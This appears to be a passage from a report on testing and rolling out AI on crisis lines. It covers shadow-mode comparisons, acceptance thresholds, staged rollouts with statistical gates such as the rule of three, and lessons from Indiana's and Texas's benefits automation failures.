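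Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. It had done almost exactly as well in an earlier test on past calls. But in live use, the software processed only about three quarters of the calls because of downtime, a problem the earlier test could not have revealed. More than four in five of its alerts in the trial were false.

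**Consent.** The Copenhagen dispatchers gave written consent, and the Danish Patient Safety Authority approved the study. Callers to a crisis line may have their words sent to an outside company, even though they never see the AI's output. The crisis line should tell them this in plain language before the conversation starts and let them refuse without losing their place in the queue. If many refuse, the results may not apply to those callers.

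The service compares the AI's answers with counsellors' decisions on the same contacts. The AI must record its answer before the counsellor's decision can influence it, and counsellors must not see that answer. For triage, the service compares the urgency that the AI and the counsellor each assigned to the contact. For a chatbot or copilot, the AI drafts a reply at each turn, and the service compares it with the reply the counsellor sent.

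**Blind rating.** Researchers in Copenhagen could check Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to see whether the AI or the dispatcher was right. No registry shows which callers to a crisis line were in danger, so experienced staff have to judge. Suppose the AI and the counsellors disagree about urgency in 100 of 2,000 contacts. Two reviewers would read all 100 without knowing which view was the AI's, and a third would decide any case they disagreed on. They should also read a random sample of the other 1,900, because the AI and the counsellor may have made the same mistake.

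The service also needs a rule for cases where the AI seems to have detected a danger that the counsellor missed. In the half of the Copenhagen trial where dispatchers could not see the software's alerts, they failed to recognise 32 cardiac arrests that it had flagged. A crisis line could send such cases to a supervisor immediately. The supervisor may change what the counsellor does, which would make the comparison less reliable, but that seems a minor drawback.

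A major limitation of shadow mode is that callers never react to the AI. The AI drafts each reply with the benefit of the counsellor's earlier work, so a chatbot can look much better than it would alone. For example, if a counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts and the caller says yes, the AI can draft an excellent reply even though it might never have asked the question. Triage of a person's first message is less affected, because the person wrote it before any counsellor replied.

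### Why a better detector didn't help dispatchers

Counsellors don't react to the AI in shadow mode either. The other half of the Copenhagen trial shows why that matters. In that half, Blomberg and colleagues compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
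| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The software typically raised its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, yet dispatchers who saw the alert were no faster. In 22 cases they never recognised the arrest, although the alert was on their screen. Dispatchers may have learned to discount the alerts because of the false alarms, but the trial didn't test this.

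The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from alerts. The researchers designed it to detect an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these cases, so an improvement that large was impossible. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

Later evidence is much the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021, of which only two were randomised trials. The Danish trial tested recognition and the other tested support for dispatch decisions. Together they showed no consistent improvement. Eleven of the studies developed models on past data, and none of those tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

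The service has to test a copilot or triage tool together with the staff who will use it. It could give counsellors practice cases with known answers and let half the counsellors use the tool, with a few errors planted in its advice. If those with the tool do no better than those without it, the tool's accuracy is of little use to callers.

### A model acceptance sheet

A model acceptance sheet records which tests the AI must pass before it deals with its first caller. The thresholds below are suggestions based on the failures described above, not an established standard. A service should set its own thresholds before it sees any test results. Even a perfect run on a few hundred cases can't rule out a rare, fatal error, so passing every test justifies only a small first stage.

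| Test | Threshold | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted high-risk cases, several runs each | No harmful or blank replies; the required safety questions and a correct referral in every run | Clinical lead |
| Scripted low-risk cases | False alarms in the busiest hour stay within the handoffs counsellors can take | Operations manager |
| Long simulated conversations, including indirect hints and requests for help with tasks | The AI responds to the danger in every conversation where the caller reveals it, however late | Clinical lead |
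| Blind review of replies | Reviewers rate the AI's replies at least as highly as counsellors' replies to the same cases | A senior counsellor from outside the project |
| Consent and data handling | Callers know about the AI and can refuse; the contract limits what the supplier may do with their words | Data protection officer |
| Shadow mode | The AI misses no more urgent contacts than counsellors do, in each language and on each shift, and meets the agreed limit on downtime | Clinical lead |
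| Staff working with the AI, for copilots and triage | Staff catch more urgent cases with it than without it, and reject planted errors | Head of training |
| Version check | The version, instructions and filters going live are the ones that passed | Technical lead |

The AI has to pass every row on the sheet that applies to its job, because a high score for tone can't make up for a missed suicide attempt. Neither the supplier nor anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date should sign anything. If a manager goes ahead despite a failed row, the sheet should record the manager's name and reasons.

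## Setting the size, length and exit conditions of each stage

An AI that has passed every test on the acceptance sheet is ready for a small first stage with real callers. Before that stage begins, the service has to decide who gets the AI, how long to wait before giving it to more people, and which results would justify expanding its use. For rare and serious failures, the answers depend mostly on how many contacts the service gets and how many of them anyone reviews.

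### Ways to divide a rollout

A service can limit an early stage in at least five ways.

| Divide by | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts, chosen at random | The AI's callers and the counsellors' callers are alike on average, so comparing them is fair | Both groups share the same counsellors, so the comparison misses effects on the queue |
| Hours | The AI can start when supervisors are on duty, or when nobody else would answer | Night callers differ from day callers |
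| Region or centre | Staff train together, and a failure stays local | Success in one place may not carry over to another |
| Type of contact | The callers in most danger stay with people | Somebody has to sort the callers correctly, and a caller's risk can change during a conversation |
| Degree of autonomy | A person can catch mistakes before they reach a caller | It saves little staff time at first |

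Most plans combine several of these. Indiana, for example, went region by region when it automated its benefits offices in waves.

A service introducing a copilot can give it to only some counsellors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, a Kenyan healthcare provider, gave an AI adviser to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. The AI ran in shadow mode for the other half, so Penda knew which warnings they would have seen. Watching clinicians at work also showed that slow computer systems were delaying the AI's advice, which testing before deployment had not revealed.

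Utah is letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already issued, in stages that give the AI more autonomy but keep its task the same. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and after that they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The riskiest step comes after patient 250, because a mistake can then reach a patient before any physician has seen it.

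Nashville's emergency communications department introduced an AI that plays callers so that 9-1-1 call-takers can practise. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes an alpha stage limited to 18 closely monitored workstations, where the developers could fix problems quickly with the trainers' help. The beta stage extended the system to more groups of users in steps. After six months, it had 190 users and had run 1,120 training sessions.

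Trainees using the Nashville system could report errors at any time. Quality assurance staff checked the reports against the recordings and found that 28% described the trainee's own mistakes. A crisis line needs a similar check before it counts a report against the AI. But the Nashville system never handled a live call, so its early faults put no callers at risk.

### Comparing the new version with the old

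Software companies routinely use canary releases, in which a small share of users gets the new version and a program compares it with the old one. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber in which a feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next four days. If a measure such as app crashes gets significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and they or the system can switch the feature off.

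On each of the first four days, a random group of the same size keeps the old version for comparison. Comparing with everyone else could mislead. Suppose a crisis line gave the AI 5% of its callers in a quiet week and 50% in a terrible one. Most of the AI's callers would come from the terrible week, so the AI would look worse than the counsellors even if it was just as good.

Zhao and colleagues compare three rules for moving to the next stage. A time-based plan moves on after a fixed period unless an alarm goes off. A power-based plan waits until there is enough data to detect a problem of a chosen size. A risk-based plan speeds up or slows down according to the results so far. The time-based rule is dangerous on a crisis line because, with few contacts, the alarm may not go off even if the AI is unsafe.

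*Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) explains that stages below 50% mainly limit the damage a bad release can do, while the 50% stage measures a release's effect. Comparisons are most precise when the two groups are the same size. On a line with 200 contacts a day, comparing 10 AI contacts with 190 human ones would take about five times as many days to reach the same precision as comparing 100 with 100.

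*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that a new method for monitoring canary releases at Netflix detected slower video starts after 65 seconds and a playback failure after 11 seconds. The company's previous approach would have taken at least 30 minutes. A crisis line with 200 contacts a day gets one about every seven minutes, so it can't detect faults nearly as fast.

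A crisis line can measure delays as Netflix does. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays instead of only the average, because a few very long delays can cause most of the harm. If an AI shortens most waits for a counsellor but doubles the longest ones, the average may not change.

### Checking the results every day

Managers of a crisis line should check the results every day, but ordinary significance tests assume a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. Each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that someone who tests after every observation and never stops will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical versions.

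Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions, testing for a difference after every new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 runs. A *sequential test*, which allows for repeated looks, gave none. Repeated checking can also make an AI look better than it is, if a manager checks the results every morning and ends the stage on the first day the AI seems to beat the counsellors.

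A simple sequential test uses a running score. Suppose the AI takes 50 contacts a day, a comparison group of counsellors takes another 50 between them, and reviewers record a lapse whenever a conversation lacks a required safety question. If the AI and the counsellors are equally reliable, each lapse is as likely to come from the AI as from the counsellors.

The score starts at 1. A lapse by the AI multiplies it by 1.5, and a lapse by a counsellor multiplies it by 0.5. When the two groups are equally reliable, the score does not rise on average, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. The score would pass 20 if the AI made the first eight lapses, or ten of the first eleven.

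These multipliers work best if the AI lapses three times as often as the counsellors. The test that Johari and colleagues recommend averages over many possible differences, so the service doesn't have to guess one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests for counts of events such as errors, and most crisis line data would be counts.

A score that stays below 20 doesn't show that the AI is safe, since there may have been too few lapses to tell. Sequential tests are also unsuited to the gravest failures. If the AI encourages a caller to attempt suicide, the service should stop it immediately instead of waiting for seven more cases.

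### Switching whole centres in random order

When a centre splits its callers between AI and counsellors, it can't easily tell whether the AI's handoffs are lengthening the queue, because both groups wait for the same counsellors. To find out, a service has to compare centres that use the AI with centres that don't.

A *stepped-wedge trial* tests a change during its rollout. Every centre begins with the old arrangement, and the centres switch one after another, in random order, until all have switched. Brown and Lilford (2006) reviewed 12 such studies and protocols in *The stepped wedge trial design*. They consider the design particularly relevant when a change will probably do more good than harm, or when it can't start everywhere at once.

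Suppose a network of four centres introduces the AI over five months. No centre has it in the first month, and one centre switches to it each month after that. In the third month, the network can compare the two centres that have the AI with the two that don't. It can also compare each centre with its own past, but that comparison is weak by itself because demand changes over time, as it has on South Korea's 109 line.

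The random order matters because centres that volunteer to go first are probably better staffed or keener on the technology. Centres still need to know their dates in advance so they can train their counsellors and schedule enough of them to take the handoffs. In an ideal trial they wouldn't know, according to the *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, but in practice they may want time to prepare.

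Hospitals have used the design for AI that does less dangerous work. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, chose it for an AI that drafts clinical notes because giving the tool to all clinicians at once was impractical. In Brazil, researchers plan to introduce AI for reading chest X-rays city by city, according to the trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*.

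*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that making some sites wait is ethically unjustified if the main purpose is to measure an effect and there is little doubt about the benefit. If a phased rollout is inevitable anyway, a stepped wedge design gives better evidence than most non-randomised alternatives.

The benefit of AI that talks to people in crisis is still in doubt, so the greater danger is a trial design that commits every centre to switching eventually. A crisis network should put a stage gate before each switch and be willing to end the trial before every centre has switched.

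### How many clean contacts are enough

Suppose reviewers have found no serious failures so far. How bad could the AI still be?

Let *p* be the share of contacts in which the AI fails seriously, and assume that the contacts are independent. The chance that one contact goes safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* contacts all do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound, find the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

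(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* contacts produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, holds for *n* above 30. After 300 contacts without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

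Suppose a crisis line gets 200 contacts a day and will tolerate at most one serious failure in 1,000. It needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 contacts with no serious failures.

| What reviewers find | Contacts needed | Days with AI on 5% of traffic | Days at 25% | Days at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 3,000 | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| One failure | About 4,740 | 474 | 95 | 24 |
| No failures, but reviewers catch only 80% of them | 3,750 | 375 | 75 | 19 |

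The second row uses the same reasoning. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 5% chance of seeing at most one failure in 4,740 contacts. The service should decide in advance whether one failure will end the stage or extend it. If it plans to pass the AI after 3,000 contacts without a failure, but to extend the stage to 4,740 contacts if there is one, an AI that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 contacts has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

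In the third row, reviewers catch only 80% of failures, so the service needs 3/(0.8 × 0.001) contacts. The service can estimate how many failures its reviewers miss by mixing known failures into the transcripts they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises anyone told that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients, and for how long.

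Only reviewed contacts count. Chen and Ma report that US emergency call centres manually check fewer than 10% of their calls. If the invented crisis line reviewed 10% of its contacts, it would need 150 days to reach 3,000 reviewed contacts, even if the AI handled every contact.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways too. Most of the 3,000 callers may not have been in danger. If one caller in five is at high risk, and the service wants the AI to miss no more than one high-risk caller in 1,000, it needs 3,000 *high-risk* callers, or 15,000 contacts. Contacts are also not fully independent, because some people call repeatedly. The service learns less from ten good conversations with the same person than from ten with different people.

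Even a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows a serious failure every five days at 200 contacts a day. Showing that the service meets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 contacts without a serious failure, which is 150 days at full traffic and more than eight years at 5% of traffic.

### What a small line can do instead

Small crisis lines can't rule out rare harms by staging alone. A line with 20 contacts a day would need over eight years to reach 3,000 contacts if the AI took 5% of traffic. At full traffic it would need 150 days, but everyone contacting the line would be using the AI throughout.

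Effects on uncommon outcomes are hard to measure even in large trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities that enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases where clinicians had AI help and in 2.0% where they did not. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Suicide attempts after a call are hard to count and may be rarer than these treatment failures, so a single crisis line is unlikely to be able to measure an effect on them directly.

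Crisis lines can pool their data. Ten lines that each review 300 clean contacts have 3,000 between them, provided they use the same version of the AI with the same instructions and count failures the same way. If their callers differ, a line can give outside evidence less weight, for example by counting each contact from elsewhere as half a contact. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends using such outside information when nobody has yet seen an event. The outside evidence should consist of reviewed contacts rather than a supplier's assurances.

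Shadow mode can collect contacts faster because it can run on all of a line's traffic without exposing anyone to the AI's responses. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses. However, it gives weaker evidence about a chatbot than about triage.

A service can also count *proxy events*, which are more common than the harm itself and tend to come before it. Examples are a skipped safety question, a reply that doesn't address a mention of pills, and a handoff that nobody picks up. To show that such an event occurs in less than 1 in 50 contacts, the service needs only 150 contacts without one. A proxy is useful only if it is linked to harm, so experienced counsellors should help choose it. Complaint rates are a poor choice for a crisis line.

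If none of this gives enough evidence, the line can give the AI a narrower role, such as copilot. For a line with 20 contacts a day, this may be the only responsible choice until larger services publish their results.

### Why stages must be long and include hard cases

Uber's example plan can move to the next stage after a day because an app crash is visible immediately, but a caller may sound calm at the end of an AI conversation and attempt suicide a week later. The Kenyan trial counted treatment failures for 14 days after each patient enrolled. If a crisis line uses the same window, a stage can't end until 14 days after its last caller.

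If a service evaluates a stage before every caller's 14-day follow-up period has ended, it counts the most recent callers as successes too early. On day 60 of a stage with 50 AI contacts a day, about 700 of the 3,000 callers would still be within their 14 days. The service can keep the AI at its current share of contacts until that period ends. Even then, it will learn only about people who agree to a follow-up and can be reached.

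Starting with easy sites or callers can limit harm, but it can also make the results misleading. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities may still be risky when it reaches all the others. Suppose an AI has a serious failure in 1 of 5,000 daytime contacts but in 1 of 200 at night. A stage of 3,000 daytime contacts has about a 55% chance of showing no failures. If the service then gives the AI 60 contacts a night, it will have a failure about every three nights on average.

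A service can start with easy contacts as long as it treats the results as evidence about those contacts alone. It should count results separately for night callers, Spanish speakers and teenagers. If a group is too small for a separate count, humans should supervise the AI more closely with that group than with others.

### A stage plan with gates

Utah has published numerical gates for a second company, Legion Health, which plans to use AI to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric medications. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a physician will review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians will review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the required agreement rises to 99%. The AI must also pass a patient to a human immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy,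 or if the patient asks for a person. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported on 2 December that the pilot had not started, so these gates are untested.

The gates are admirably specific, but an agreement rate is a poor measure of serious failures. The first gate allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests, whether they concern a missing detail or a suicidal patient. Even if none of the 250 requests produced a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

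Doctronic's results show that a service must also define agreement precisely. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, after five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's AI recommended. When a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the renewals were considered appropriate by at least one physician. With a 95% threshold, the AI would fail by the first measure but pass by the second.

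The following plan is for the invented line with 200 contacts a day, after its AI has passed shadow mode. It includes only callers who accept the AI, and draws them at random from every hour, language and type of contact. A "serious failure" means the AI encourages harm or doesn't act on a danger the caller revealed. The plan assumes reviewers catch 80% of these failures.

| Stage | Who gets the AI | Length | Gate |
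|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved replies | 5% of callers (10 a day); a counsellor approves each reply before it goes out | 30 days, plus 14 for follow-up | Counsellors find no harmful draft in 300 contacts |
| 2. Live supervision | 10% (20 a day); a counsellor reads along and can take over | 30 days, plus 14 | No serious failure in 600 contacts; every takeover happens within a minute |
| 3. Next-day review | 25% (50 a day); reviewers read every transcript by the next day | 75 days, plus 14 | No serious failure in 3,750 contacts; a counsellor picks up every urgent handoff within the agreed time |
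| 4. Comparison | 50% (100 a day); reviewers read 25 AI and 25 counsellor conversations a day, and an AI judge screens the rest | 30 days, plus 14 | The AI skips safety questions no more often than counsellors, within a margin set in advance; waits for a counsellor are no longer than before |

The four stages take 221 days. Reviewing 50 transcripts a day at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 staff hours, which the budget has to include. The plan stops at 50% because going to 100% would remove the comparison group and leave the counsellors with only handoffs.

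At each gate the service can advance a stage, stay where it is or go back one. A serious failure pauses the AI immediately. If the service then changes the AI, the count of clean contacts should restart from zero. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* notes that an updated feature should technically go through a whole new release, though it reserves this for significant changes. A change to how an AI responds to danger is clearly significant.

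### The objection that staging costs lives

When a crisis line is already missing calls, each extra day of a slow rollout leaves more callers without an answer. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), a paper on automating phased releases, calls this the opportunity cost of launching a beneficial feature slowly. South Korea's 109 line left about 586 calls a day unanswered in the first quarter of 2026. If an AI answered a quarter of those calls during a 60-day stage, about 26,000 would still go unanswered.

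This serious objection would be decisive if everyone knew that the AI helped. But an AI can be worse than an unanswered phone if it encourages someone to attempt suicide or discourages them from seeking help elsewhere. Seven months is also not unusually slow. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), Duke's health system took more than nine months to go from the first users to the official launch of an AI that searches patient records for staff.

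A service can also move through the stages faster without weakening its exit conditions. Proving a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 contacts at any speed, and an AI that fails exactly that often will fail about three of those callers. A small stage mainly limits how many more people the AI talks to before anyone notices a problem. If reviewers take 14 days to find a failure, an AI with 10 contacts a day will talk to another 140 people first, and one with 200 a day will talk to another 2,800. If they find it by the next day, those numbers fall to about 10 and 200. Paying for faster review is therefore the best way to make larger stages safe.

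The service can also start by offering the AI only to callers who would otherwise get no answer, and leave everyone else with counsellors. At this stage it could reasonably accept a higher rate of clumsy or unhelpful replies, but not a higher rate of replies that encourage harm.

A crisis line should also measure the benefits from the first day. Utah left most of its outcome measures for later phases, and about three months into the Doctronic pilot the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A crisis line could at least count how many of the AI's callers would otherwise have gone unanswered, how many stayed to talk, and how many reached a counsellor afterwards.

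## What happened when benefits agencies automated casework

Indiana, Texas, Michigan and Australia all automated work that benefits staff used to do, and all four later had to undo at least part of the change. Their systems applied fixed rules, matched databases and sent people to call centres. These systems were not AI in today's sense, so their lessons for a crisis line are about rollout and reversal.

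### Indiana's contract with IBM

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a 10-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP (food assistance), TANF (cash for poor families with children) and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes). About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state kept the final say on who qualified. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses court documents and the records of nearly 3 million recipients to reconstruct what happened next.

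Before automation, each family had a local caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the forms. The new system split each case into tasks in a computerised queue, and callers spoke to a different operator each time. Recipients also had to resubmit documents that the state held only on paper. An application could be refused over a single missing document, and the refusal letters didn't explain what was wrong. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman with terminal cancer who lost her benefits because she was in hospital and missed a renewal interview, even though she had phoned the call centre to explain.

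Indiana's system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Officials left the most populous counties for later because they expected the change to be harder there. *Public Benefits Privatization and Modernization* (Mannix, LaCheen and colleagues, 2008) pointed out at the time that Indiana had run no pilot. The first 12 counties were the closest the state came to a test.

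The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Call centre workers sometimes recommended refusing applications early to make their performance look more timely. A crisis line that judged its AI by how fast it closed conversations would risk the same problem.

Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, when the system was running in 59 of the state's 92 counties. This protected people in the other 33, but those in the automated counties stayed on the system for about 11 months after officials had decided it worked too poorly to extend. The state asked IBM for a corrective plan in March, agreed its terms in July and ended the contract in December. Indiana then moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and offered more face-to-face help, while keeping some of the modernisation.

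A crisis line's stage plan should also state what happens to callers who are already using a system when it fails its gate.

### How much enrolment fell

Comparing the number of recipients before and after the change would be misleading, because the recession that began in late 2007 was pushing more people onto benefits everywhere. Suppose a county had 1,000 SNAP recipients before IBM arrived and 1,020 a year later, while similar counties without IBM went from 1,000 to 1,200. The automated county would then have 15% fewer recipients than the 1,200 it would otherwise have had.

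This is the idea behind a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in places that got the new system with the change in places that didn't. Wu and Meyer's basic equation is

log(*y*) = *μ* + *δ* + *βD* + *γX* + *ε*

where *y* is the number of recipients in a given county and month. The term *μ* covers lasting differences between counties, *δ* covers anything that affected all counties in that month, and *X* stands for population and demographics. *D* is 1 once a county has the IBM system and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is whatever is left over. The effect of automation is *β*. If *β* is −0.10, automation reduced the number of recipients by roughly 10%. To follow the effect over time, Wu and Meyer estimated a separate *β* for each quarter.

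Wu and Meyer assume that enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without IBM. Nobody can observe that, but they offer good reasons to believe it. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, through several recessions, and unemployment also followed similar paths. They left out the state's two largest counties, which were unlike any of the automated ones.

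Wu and Meyer also looked at programmes that IBM didn't handle. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely differed between the two groups, as it should if automation caused the other declines. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2–3% in the automated counties. They suggest that people no longer heard about the programme from their caseworkers, though the fall could also mean that the two groups were not perfectly comparable. A separate comparison of Indiana with a weighted mix of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, also showed a clear fall in SNAP enrolment.

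| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect on recipients after one year | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months, plus a report of every income change | −24% | None six years after launch |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3% four years after the system ended, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −2% four years after the system ended |

The Medicaid results are the least certain, because they lose statistical significance when Wu and Meyer account for counties having switched in regional groups. If the lasting drop is real, some people who lost coverage, or never got it, were still without it years after the caseworkers returned. IZA, which issued *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* as a discussion paper, lists it as forthcoming in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

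TANF enrolment fell much more than Medicaid enrolment, probably mainly because the programmes differed in how often recipients had to prove their eligibility and how much help they had in doing it. Wu and Meyer looked only at people who had been receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid when the rollout began. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. TANF recipients were poorer on average and may have been less able to cope with the new system, but that probably wasn't the main cause, since the same people kept one benefit and lost another.

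Automation also changed who received help, and averages hid part of this. People who dropped off SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than the comparison with other counties would predict, and higher rates of disability. Among new applicants, by contrast, the system mostly deterred people who were less needy. Overall, recipients were slightly needier than before, which would usually count as better targeting. Overpayments also fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country. An official who watched those two figures would have seen an improvement while some of the poorest families were losing their food assistance.

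### Expanding before the renewals came due

If much of the damage happened at renewal, the stages were too short to show the full effect on Medicaid. Medicaid recipients typically renewed every 12 months. Assuming renewal dates were spread evenly over the year, only about 5 in 12 recipients in the first 12 counties had come up for renewal when the second wave began. By the third wave, seven months after the first, about 7 in 12 had, and some of the latest renewals would still have been waiting to be processed.

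But slow renewals don't justify the third wave, because TANF and SNAP recipients renewed more often. Six months after the first launch, SNAP receipt in those 12 counties had already fallen by 10%, while it was rising steadily in the counties without IBM. Indiana had monthly enrolment counts for every county, so in the spring of 2008 officials could have made roughly the same comparison as Wu and Meyer.

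The harm would have been harder to detect in the later waves. In the second and third groups of counties, SNAP receipt fell by only 3% or less in six months, partly because the recession brought in new applicants just as IBM arrived. Without a comparison group, a manager might have concluded that the early problems were nearly fixed. Wu and Meyer found smaller effects in the later counties even after accounting for the recession. Those counties may have prepared better, or they may have spent less time on the system before the contract ended.

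The US Department of Agriculture, which funds food assistance, set something like a stage gate for Indiana. Mannix and colleagues report that the state had to meet milestones for system and operational readiness before it received further funding. The department also required data on vulnerable groups, and its reviewers found longer delays and late screening for emergency food stamps. Readiness milestones can show that the phones work and staff are trained, but a gate should also include an outcome, such as how many eligible people still receive benefits three months after their renewal date.

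### How Texas lost the staff it decided to keep

Texas had started with a much smaller first stage. In June 2005 its Health and Human Services Commission signed a five-year, $899 million contract with a group of companies led by the consulting firm Accenture. The companies would run call centres and help process applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. The state expected to save $646 million.

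The new system opened in two counties in and around Austin in January 2006. If the pilot went well, 20 more counties would join in April, and the rest of the state within 12 months. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission's *Health and Human Services Eligibility System Transition Plan* (2007) acknowledges that this timetable depended largely on the budget, because legislators had already removed funding for nearly 4,000 staff posts.

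Callers to the pilot's call centres couldn't get through, or reached staff who didn't know the rules well enough to help. Accenture's group had also taken over the state's children's health insurance programme, and monthly complaints about it rose from 592 in January to 1,350 in March. The new operation mistakenly marked about 27,000 children's coverage as expired, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2006). In April the commission postponed the expansion to the next 20 counties and asked for improvements. It suspended the pilot in May when it didn't see enough of them.

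This worked as a stage gate. For food stamps and Medicaid, the damage from the call centres was largely confined to two counties, and the state took back critical work after four months.

Texas staged the system's rollout but not the job cuts. In October 2005, three months before the pilot opened, The Austin Chronicle (2005) reported that 2,900 eligibility workers had learned by email that the state would no longer need them. Most of them worked far from the two pilot counties. They had good reason to look for other jobs, whatever the pilot showed.

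When the pilot ran into trouble, the Texas Health and Human Services Commission tried to keep its workers. In May 2006 it offered retention bonuses of $1,800 and promised no layoffs for a year, according to Hughes (2006) in the *Houston Chronicle*. It also cut its planned layoffs from 1,900 to at most 900. By early 2007 it was promising no layoffs at all and turning 900 temporary posts into regular ones, according to its *Transforming Eligibility Services* (2007).

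The offer came too late for many workers. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission's *Eligibility System Update* (2008) shows that 31.1% of eligibility staff, and 43.2% of those in the Austin region, left in the 2006 financial year.

| Financial year | Filled eligibility posts | Benefit recipients per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,703 | 814 |
| 2006 | 5,975 | 946 |
| 2007 | 6,382 | 849 |
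| 2008 (budgeted) | 7,136 | 782 |

The number of filled posts recovered within two years, but the staff's experience took longer to rebuild. Between September 2007 and February 2008 the commission hired 800 people and lost 676, a net gain of 124. A unit that handled children's Medicaid cases, mostly in Austin, began 2007 with 108 staff and lost 70 employees in the last six months of that financial year.

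Applicants waited longer as a result. In March 2006, during the failing pilot, Texas processed 80% of food stamp applications on time. Mannix and colleagues report that in December 2007, 19 months after the commission suspended the pilot, the state processed only 59% on time in the pilot area. For Medicaid the figure was 71%. The commission told legislators that the threat of large layoffs had eroded its workforce and its performance.

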